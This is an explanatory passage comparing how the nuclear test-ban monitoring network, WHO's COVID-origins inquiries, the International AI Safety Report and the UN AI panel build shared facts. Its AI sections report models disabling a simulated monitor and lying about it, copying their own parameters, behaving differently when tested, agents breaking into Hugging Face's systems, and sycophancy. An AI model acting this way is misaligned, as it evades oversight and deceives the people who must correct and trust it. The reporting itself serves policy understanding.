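The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, which detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low sound in the air, or radioactive material in the air. The host countries run most of the stations, but the readings go to the International Data Centre in Vienna with a digital signature that would reveal tampering. Every member state can have all the raw data and the Centre's analysis. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, is modest in size, with 301 staff from 90 countries and a budget of $129 million in 2023 (CTBTO, 2023).

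A seismologist can estimate the distance to an event from one station's record. The fastest waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres per second and a slower type at roughly 4.5, so over a distance of *d* kilometres the slower waves arrive *d*/4.5 – *d*/8 seconds later. A gap of 97 seconds means the event was about 1,000 kilometres away, and distances from three stations give its location. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose first waves are equally strong. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because nobody can drill a test shaft 50 kilometres deep.

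The Centre can use such criteria to screen out events that look natural. But under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, member states make the final judgement about what an event was. A government can therefore accept the Centre's data without giving an international body the power to accuse it or its allies.

North Korea's test of February 12, 2013, shows how this works. The network's stations, including 94 seismic ones, detected the tremor, and member states had a first estimate of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The CTBTO described the event as explosion-like. It could not tell from the tremor alone whether the explosion was nuclear, because enough conventional explosives would have shaken the ground the same way. In April, 55 days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive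 forms of xenon, a gas that can seep out through rock. One form loses half its radioactivity in about five days and the other in about twelve, so the ratio between them changes over time and can be used to date the gas. The ratio at Takasaki matched the one expected from a nuclear explosion on the date of the tremor.

By then the UN Security Council had unanimously condemned the test, with China and Russia voting in favour. But North Korea had boasted about the test, so nobody had much reason to dispute it. An event in August 1997 was a better trial of the system. American officials suspected that Russia had set off an explosion at its Arctic test site. Seismologists using data from several countries placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and within months the US government accepted that it had not been a nuclear test. In a CTBTO anniversary book, an early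 staff member recalls that the organisation could soon show that "a certain event was not a nuclear explosion".

Shared data don't settle everything. Seismologists estimate an explosion's power *Y*, in thousands of tonnes of TNT, from its magnitude *m* with a rule such as

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *a* depends on the rock and the depth of the explosion. The Centre measured North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, at magnitude 6.1. If *a* is 4.45, the explosion was equivalent to about 160,000 tonnes of TNT, and if *a* is 4.3, about 250,000. Japan's government published the lower figure and NORSAR the higher one. South Korea, whose own network gave a magnitude of only 5.7, estimated 50,000. North Korea knows the rock and the depth, and has not shared them. The governments still agreed on when and where the explosion had happened, which was enough for them to act on.

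The treaty itself is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine were missing, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Until all nine ratify, the CTBTO cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, and countries send their data voluntarily. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister pointed out that Russia had no obligation to share the readings, and some of the stations later resumed transmitting. The network therefore also depends on goodwill, but no single government can disable it by withholding data. It has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations.

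### The joint study in Wuhan

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had no comparable source of data of its own. In May 2020 its member states asked it to help find out how SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had reached humans. WHO cannot investigate inside a country without that country's consent, so it agreed the terms of a joint study with China. International and Chinese experts worked together from January 14 to February 10, 2021, mostly in Wuhan, where doctors had found the first known cases. Chinese scientists had already collected and analyzed much of the data, and the international experts reviewed their results.

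The joint report, which WHO (2021) published that March, ranked four explanations. The team thought it likely to very likely that the virus had passed from bats to people through another animal, and possible to likely that it had come directly from bats. It rated arrival on frozen food as possible and a laboratory accident as extremely unlikely.

The objections began at once. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said team members had told him of difficulties "in accessing raw data" (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). He also thought the team had not examined the laboratory explanation thoroughly enough. The United States and 13 other governments complained in a joint statement that the experts had lacked complete, original data and samples. One of the investigators had already said China refused to hand over raw data on early cases (Inquirer,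 *Data withheld from team probing COVID-19 origins in China*).

Peter Daszak, who led the team's work on animals, disagreed. He said he had found trust and openness among his Chinese colleagues and received important new data. But his organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicions. China also rejected the criticism. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) lists the meetings and visits the government arranged, including a video conference with the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, Shi Zhengli.

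The dispute over raw data mattered because the summaries already reflected choices about how to analyze the data. Chinese reviewers had searched 76,253 medical files from late 2019 for earlier cases. They used a strict definition that required typical changes on a lung scan, so they would have missed milder cases. An expert with the files could have repeated the search with a looser definition, but one with only the result could do little more than point out the weakness. The Geneva seismologists had the same problem in 1984, when they received each other's readings without the waveforms.

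### What the advisory group never received

In November 2021 WHO set up a standing panel of 27 independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). After 52 meetings, SAGO reported in *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, June 2025) that the weight of the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The Huanan seafood market in Wuhan had helped the virus to spread, but SAGO could not tell whether the first infection happened there. It found no good evidence that the virus had come in on frozen food or that anyone had deliberately altered it. SAGO could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received the information needed to judge.

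SAGO had no access to original raw data from any source. WHO had asked at least three governments for information:

| Government | What WHO asked for | Outcome by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | Not released |
| China | Details of the animals sold at the market and tests at the farms that supplied them | Not provided |
| China | Staff health records and safety audits from the Wuhan laboratories | Refused |
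| United States | The data behind its intelligence assessments | Not provided |
| Germany | The data behind a government report | Reply that the report was unfinished |

China carried out some of the recommended work. Its scientists tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan donors and reported no infections before December 2019. But in an April 2025 white paper, the government said the search within China was finished, suggested that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad, and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries.

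One dataset that was released late shows how much the missing ones could matter. In January 2020 Chinese scientists took swabs from stalls, cages and drains at the market, and 73 of the 923 environmental samples they eventually collected tested positive for the virus. They did not release the genetic sequences from the January samples until 2023, and SAGO learned of the sequences only when foreign researchers found and analysed them. Some of the positive swabs came from stalls that also held genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. SAGO now considers this the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover from animals, though it does not prove that the animals were infected. All 457 animals sampled in and around the market tested negative, but few belonged to susceptible species, and traders had probably removed many animals before the sampling began.

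Tracing such animals is feasible. When the related SARS virus reappeared in people in late 2003, Chinese researchers found it in 14 of 18 animals at one market in Guangdong, then tested the breeding farms in 12 provinces that supplied the market. SAGO has seen no comparable study of the farms behind the Wuhan market.

The group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. The other 23 restated their position in February 2026. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026) wrote in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that no one can be certain until governments meet the outstanding requests. SAGO's first term ended in October 2025, and WHO has called for candidates for a second.

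### Intelligence agencies and secret evidence

American intelligence agencies could use intercepted messages and informants as well as published science, and they still disagreed. By 2023 their assessments, as SAGO summarised them, stood as follows:

| Agency | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
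| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA and one other agency | Undecided | None given |

In this vocabulary, low confidence means that the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability, and moderate confidence means that it is credible but poorly corroborated. In January 2025 the CIA favored a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Two months later, German newspapers reported that in 2020 their country's foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent.

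US intelligence agencies agreed on some points, including that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. According to their 2021 assessment, they differed mostly because they gave different weight to intelligence reports and scientific papers, and because both had gaps. More secrecy did not produce firmer facts, and it kept other governments from checking the conclusions, which therefore could not serve as a shared factual baseline.

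The American and Chinese governments have both adopted official accounts that go further than their published evidence. China's white paper cited no new evidence for its frozen-goods explanation, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies, released almost 400 pages of records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, referring to Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute. DiResta (2026) objected that the documents do not support that claim. One of them, a May 2020 assessment from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that the conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus had existed at the Wuhan institute. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment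 found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that the laboratory's analysts still gave equal weight to a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural virus and a natural spillover. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that has long pressed for more investigation of the laboratory theory, so its caution about these records is more persuasive.

Washington has also been withholding evidence. The intelligence office says it cannot release more records. A retired CIA officer disputes this, saying that intelligence reports on the subject remained readable after redaction (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

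### Why more experts could not settle it

The missing records might have brought experts closer to agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one expert gives an animal origin an 80 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. The laboratory then opens its records, which show no sign of an accident, and both experts think such records are 50 times more likely if there was no accident. Multiplying each expert's odds by 50 raises the first's estimate to 99.5 percent and the second's to about 93 percent. More meetings without the records would leave them at 80 and 20 percent.

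The figure of 50 depends on the second expert trusting the records. If that expert suspects that someone has altered the files, clean records are barely more likely under one explanation than under the other, so they hardly change the expert's opinion. This may already be true of the Wuhan records, more than six years after the outbreak. The nuclear network avoids much of this problem because its stations digitally sign and send their readings before anyone knows whether those readings will embarrass a government.

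SAGO had a mandate from WHO's member states, recognised experts and a published method, but it still could not choose between the two main explanations with certainty. The CTBTO's treaty is not in force and it has no authority to rule on whether an event was a nuclear test, yet its members can agree within hours on where a tremor occurred. Part of the difference is that an underground explosion sends waves through the whole planet, while evidence of a first infection, like evidence of a fault inside a company's AI model, may exist in only one place under one owner. But the Chinese scientists who swabbed the market had evidence within weeks of the outbreak, and an agreement to share genetic sequences from such swabs automatically would have given foreign experts that evidence three years earlier than they received it.

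## The International AI Safety Report

Like the WHO's advisers on the origin of COVID-19, experts who assess AI for governments depend on what the owners of the evidence choose to release. They have no equivalent of the network of stations that detects nuclear tests. The International AI Safety Report is the longest-running attempt to build agreed facts about AI under these conditions. It reviews existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and summarizes the findings on abilities, risks and safeguards. Its writers run no experiments and cannot demand a company's files.

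### A commission from Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries there included the United States and China, but not Russia. According to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), they agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced models. The report was to summarise existing research within a narrow scope and recommend no policies.

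Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, to chair the report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC as its inspiration. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on February 3, 2026, each shortly before an international summit.

### No government approves the text

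The rules, published as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final say over the report's scope, writers and wording. Each participating government or organisation nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The chair tries to bring the panel to consensus and decides if that fails. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

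Bengio, the chair, and 33 other writers produced the second edition. They say they jointly had full discretion over its content, with ultimate responsibility resting with the chair (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, senior academic advisers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then commented on a combined draft. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, so neither a ministry nor a company could remove a sentence.

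Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and in Berlin in 2014 they removed most of one summary's text on international cooperation. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, does not require this approval, so governments cannot remove text this way. It is also produced much faster. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and appeared about two months later.

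Governments supported the International AI Safety Report, but none has accepted its findings. The report's disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of those governments or even of the chair. A negotiator can therefore reject any finding without contradicting an earlier decision by their own government. Governments also don't see one another accept findings, whereas they do in the IPCC's approval sessions.

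The panel makes up for a little of this because its members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Some are officials well placed to do so, such as France's national AI coordinator and a director-general in a Turkish ministry. Others are academics, including China's nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of the two Aegean governments, only Türkiye has its own nominee. Greece, which was not at Bletchley Park, is represented through the EU.

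### A firm finding: AI in cyberattacks

In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues report "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI". They add that nobody knows whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. A rise in recorded attacks might be due to AI or to better detection.

The report cites several kinds of evidence on AI and hacking. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Criminals sell ready-made AI hacking tools on underground markets. The evidence about state-linked hackers comes mainly from AI developers' own analyses of how people misused their products. Other experts have to take much of this on trust because the developers hold the logs. The report marks company references with an asterisk,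 which at least lets readers see where it relies on them.

They also grade AI's part in four recent trends:

| Threat | Trend, 2024–2025 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Steady at a high level | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising | Limited, probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of attack tools | Rising | Some, but probably secondary |

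Unlike the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report attaches no percentage to "very likely". Instead, it gives a reason for each grade, such as how many sources report the practice. That is probably sensible, because there are no statistics for calculating a percentage, but it leaves more room for two readers to interpret the same words differently.

Countries can share a finding more easily when it leaves out who was responsible. In November 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an attack. The report names neither the company nor any country. Bengio was more specific in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview given for the launch, where he pointed to attacks that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group.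 Whatever the reason for the omission, a Chinese official can accept the report's sentence without accepting the accusation. Similarly, the test-ban data centre locates a tremor and leaves it to member states to say what it was.

### A disputed finding: loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It gives no probability and states that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", citing six works by people who think even human extinction is plausible and four by people who think such catastrophes are implausible.

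The International AI Safety Report usefully splits the dispute over loss of control into three questions that evidence can help answer: whether AI systems would have the abilities needed to escape control, whether they would tend to use those abilities to escape, and whether people would deploy them where escape is possible.

On abilities, the International AI Safety Report describes a laboratory study in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it took to be its own parameters to a new server. However, AI agents in 2025 lost track of long tasks and could not pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. The evidence on tendencies is thinner. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved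 the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This shows that a system can learn a goal nobody intended, though the goal in this case was not dangerous.

The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". It added that there was too little evidence to tell how the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop.

The International AI Safety Report also explains why economists disagree about jobs. Some expect AI to have a modest effect on employment and others a severe one, and much of the difference depends on whether they assume that AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. A finance minister can learn from this what to watch, even though the report doesn't settle which economists are right.

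The report's text on loss of control soon became dated. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The International AI Safety Report had discussed the same three conditions largely on the basis of laboratory studies.

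The two bodies define loss of control differently, however. For the UN panel, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the agents. Two delegations could therefore agree on what the agents did but disagree on whether the incident was a loss of control, each quoting a report that Bengio had chaired or co-chaired.

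### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to handle AI risks before they have conclusive evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave their citizens unprotected.

Suppose a government can introduce a safeguard now at a cost of 10, or wait a year for better evidence and lose 60 if the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If the safeguard is certain to work, acting now is worthwhile when 60*p* is more than 10, so when *p* is above 1/6. But early evidence is often too limited to show which safeguards work. If this one has only a 50 percent chance of working, *p* must be above 1/3. A government that puts *p* at 10 percent will wait in either case, and one that puts it at 40 percent will act in either case.

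A shared assessment helps most when it brings those two estimates closer together. The report may do that for cyberattacks, but it gives no figure for loss of control, so each government keeps the estimate it already had.

AI companies have already had to decide whether to act on weak evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. The companies had no proof of the danger, but they acted early and bore the cost themselves.

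The dilemma assumes that waiting produces better evidence. That is usually true for the climate, where another decade of temperature readings narrows the estimates. It is less certain for AI, because the International AI Safety Report also found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A dangerous ability could then go unnoticed until the model is in use, and an extra year of tests would be less informative than it seems.

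### Updates between editions

The report's writers decided during 2025 that publishing once a year was too slow. They released a "Key Update" on capabilities in October (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and another on safeguards and risk management in November (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) justifies the change with two examples of recent progress. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent in January to about 25 percent by the autumn. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems completed half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours.

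Two delegations could quote figures from the same team and still seem to disagree widely. The 2026 edition puts the length of programming task that AI agents can "reliably" complete at about half an hour. The official announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers to tasks that would take a programmer several hours. Both can be true, since an agent that often succeeds at long tasks may be reliable only on short ones.

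The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. It adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

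### Which governments back it

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries for the second, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States nominated a member for the first edition but not for the second.

A lawyer from the US Commerce Department was still on the report's panel in July 2025. Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason. It may have disliked the content, but its general policy is enough to explain the decision. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the United States opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. About a third of the report's writers work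 at American institutions, so it kept American expertise without the government's backing, as the IPCC has. The difference is that the strongest AI companies are American, and the US government is now the one least committed to the report's findings about them.

China still backs the report and has a nominee on the panel. Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. Such backing means that a government nominated someone and sent comments, not that it agreed to any particular sentence.

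The report's effect on policy is harder to trace. The Montreal Protocol obliges its parties to consult their expert panels, but governments have no obligation to consult this report. According to the official announcement, the findings would inform India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, though Bengio told Transformer beforehand that he did not expect a treaty there. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a page on its industry department's website, summarises the findings and concludes that developers and policymakers need to adopt suitable risk management. That is a mild policy recommendation, which the report's writers are not allowed to make, but it is far from a rule.

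The report's idea that has spread furthest is probably the evidence dilemma. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel said in almost the same terms that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time it is clear it may be too late to act. Because Bengio co-chairs that panel, the similarity is only weak evidence that governments were persuaded.

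### What critics object to, and the replies

The choice of experts is easy to criticize. Bengio appoints the writers and settles the wording, and he also campaigns on the subject. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the council that it faced an unprecedented threat from uncontrolled AI. A government that doubts this can fairly question whether a report he leads is as policy-neutral as it is meant to be. At the IPCC, no single person chooses the authors.

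The reply rests partly on the report's rules, which require a breadth of views and an account of where experts disagree, and partly on who took part. The 2026 writers included Sayash Kapoor and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, both of Princeton and both known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" and that fears of catastrophe are overdrawn. Bengio also tries to keep his roles separate. In an interview with Transformer, he made the case for an international agreement expressly as a researcher and not as the report's chair, though outsiders may find that distinction hard to believe.

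Another objection is that the report concentrates on extreme risks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that role for the machine-learning conference, notes that AI experts disagree most about these risks. On that view, a body seeking shared facts has chosen the topics where it is least likely to find them. Bengio and colleagues reply that a careful review is most useful where understanding is weakest, because the dilemma is sharpest there, and that other assessments cover the rest. Events in 2026 have helped their case. But the narrower scope makes the report less salient to many governments, which care more about bias and access than about AI agents out of control. India's minister used part of his foreword to ask for fair access to computing and data.

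*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the report on different grounds. It praises the first edition's conclusions as comprehensive but draws on the engineering study of accidents to argue that a model's reliability is not the same as safety, because the people and organisations around the model also affect whether something goes wrong. The 2026 edition accepts some of this, since one of its three conditions for loss of control concerns where people deploy an AI system and what they allow it to do there.

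The writers have only partly dealt with the problems of geography and language. Nearly all of them work in Europe or North America, though Kwan Yee Ng is at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The national studies they cite on employment come from the United States, Denmark and Britain, and they acknowledge that data on who uses AI at work is scarce outside the United States. Their map of AI use around the world relies largely on data from people running Microsoft Windows, adjusted for countries where few people own a computer. The British government issued the 2025 summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The translations help more people read the findings but don't add research published in those languages.

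Speed is the hardest complaint to answer because the remedies conflict. Carnegie Endowment (2024), reporting on an expert meeting it held with Oxford's AI governance institute, warned that including more governments slows the process and that requiring peer-reviewed work excludes companies' latest information. It concluded that no single body could do everything. Bengio's team chose speed. The report's rules allow high-quality sources that have not been peer-reviewed, and the updates shortened the wait. Even so, the most important incident of 2026 happened within six months of the second edition.

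### Plans for the next edition

Plans for a third edition are vague. The British government agreed with the other participants to provide the secretariat until they find a suitable long-term international host, and future reports are to appear on the project's own website. The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models and supplied some of the evidence cited in the report. The British Crown holds the copyright. A new host would have to provide money and staff, and would need the consent of governments that have so far only been asked to nominate an expert.

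## The UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations put its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to a vote of all 193 member states, whereas the governments behind the International AI Safety Report nominated experts to it but never voted on it. The vote gives the UN panel a stronger claim to legitimacy, particularly in countries that were not represented at the Bletchley Park summit. The panel has so far published a broad report on AI and a short brief on one incident, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems.

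### From a compact to forty members

Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. World leaders adopted the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled the details without a vote in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

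The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then had to propose 40 members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. The final list has two Americans, two Chinese, one Russian and a member from Türkiye, but no one from Greece.

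In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members recorded no vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all supported the panel, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

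The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic competition. The panel has no power to regulate and had not yet published any findings, so the objection was to the UN's involvement in AI.

China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, as a core issue. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted the vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

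### A panel without a plenary

The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. They must produce one policy-relevant report a year that makes no policy recommendations, and they can add short thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs may report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views but, unlike at the IPCC, no plenary of governments sets the panel's questions or approves its text.

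Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations over the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel that might let governments influence the findings. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

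Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors. They limited the UN to administrative and logistical support, and called on the expertise of several agencies because they did not want to entrust this support to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In practice, that office coordinates the panel's secretariat, and its staff also handle fundraising and communications.

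Governments could not agree on detailed working principles for the panel, so they adopted Resolution 79/325, which Oweke calls vague and attributes to political expediency. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The resolution does not specify how such rules should be set for the UN panel.

The negotiators were much more precise about military AI. The second draft of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned only that the Compact's commitments applied to the non-military domain. The third added that the resolution did not touch military AI. The fourth, in July, restricted the panel's own activities to the non-military domain, and the Assembly kept that wording. The panel's members interpret it strictly, leaving out autonomous weapons and any military aspect of chemical and biological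 misuse. The line is harder to draw for hacking, because the same AI agent could break into a company's network for a criminal or for an army.

### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Oweke notes that the IPCC's much slower cycle leaves time for extensive review.

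The panel's members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and say that none of them has to endorse every point, so no single member can block a finding. But they don't record who disagreed about what or use a graded confidence scale like the IPCC's. A negotiator therefore can't tell whether all 40 members accept a finding or only 25 do.

The report shows signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. According to the economics chapter, roughly 60 percent of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The UN offers the summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so an official who reads only Arabic or Chinese could take an American figure for a global one.

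The members also went beyond their mandate in places. They wrote that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how AI systems are designed, and they called a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists a promising option. Both ideas may be sensible, but a government that wants to dismiss the report can say that the panel was not supposed to make recommendations.

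For negotiators, the most useful passage may be the list of subjects on which the panel could not draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies;
- how AI affects employment;
- how much AI helps private groups to make chemical or biological weapons;
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle;
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to disposal;
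- whether existing rules and codes of conduct work;
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to changes in society.

The panel cites forecasts ranging from less than 1 percent of extra productivity over ten years to 5–7 percent more output over the same period, and far more if AI automates nearly everything. Its members attribute much of the difference to assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and what new work appears. Two finance ministries could accept that explanation and still base their budgets on very different forecasts.

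The panel may have inferred too much from its employment evidence. It compares a 15 percent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Danish data, and treats the difference as evidence that institutions matter. But the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the difference could come from what each study measured.

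### Companies choose which evidence to share

Private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. The panel reports that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment.

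A government can't interpret a company's test results unless it also knows about any tests the company left out. Suppose, for example, that a safe model passes 90 percent of the tests for some dangerous behaviour and an unsafe one passes 50 percent. A company reports eight tests, all passed. If it ran only those eight, the result is (0.9 / 0.5)⁸, or about 110, times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it ran 20 and picked eight passes to report, the result is almost no evidence that the model is safe, because an unsafe model would pass at least eight of 20 tests about 87 percent of the time.

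More tests won't necessarily solve the problem, since models may recognise when they are being tested. Researchers are developing tools that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use these on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access. Monitoring after release is also limited. Companies can see how customers use their closed models, but nobody can fully track how people use open-weight models they have downloaded.

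In describing companies' control over safety evidence, the panel cites the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads both bodies, so a government that finds the same statement in both documents should not count it as two independent findings.

### Deepfakes, flattery and national models

The panel devotes a chapter, mostly about the public, to the ways AI "can erode the shared reality". AI makes evidence easy to fabricate, and researchers counted 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Fabrication also makes it easier to deny real evidence, which the panel calls the "liar's dividend". People can also use AI to generate thousands of messages that fake public agreement.

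Chatbots can also persuade people. In research that the panel cites, post-training alone made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions to the model increased its persuasiveness by up to another 27 percent. Reviewers judged that 15 to 40 percent of the claims from models optimised this way were probably misinformation, yet the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. The panel also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Developers encourage this, often unintentionally, because people prefer answers that agree with them.

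The panel's examples of flattery involve vulnerable users, including teenagers in distress, but flattery could affect diplomats too. If the Greek and Turkish delegations both used the same sycophantic model, each might get answers favoring its own claim to the islets. Sharing one system would then give them no more common ground than using two.

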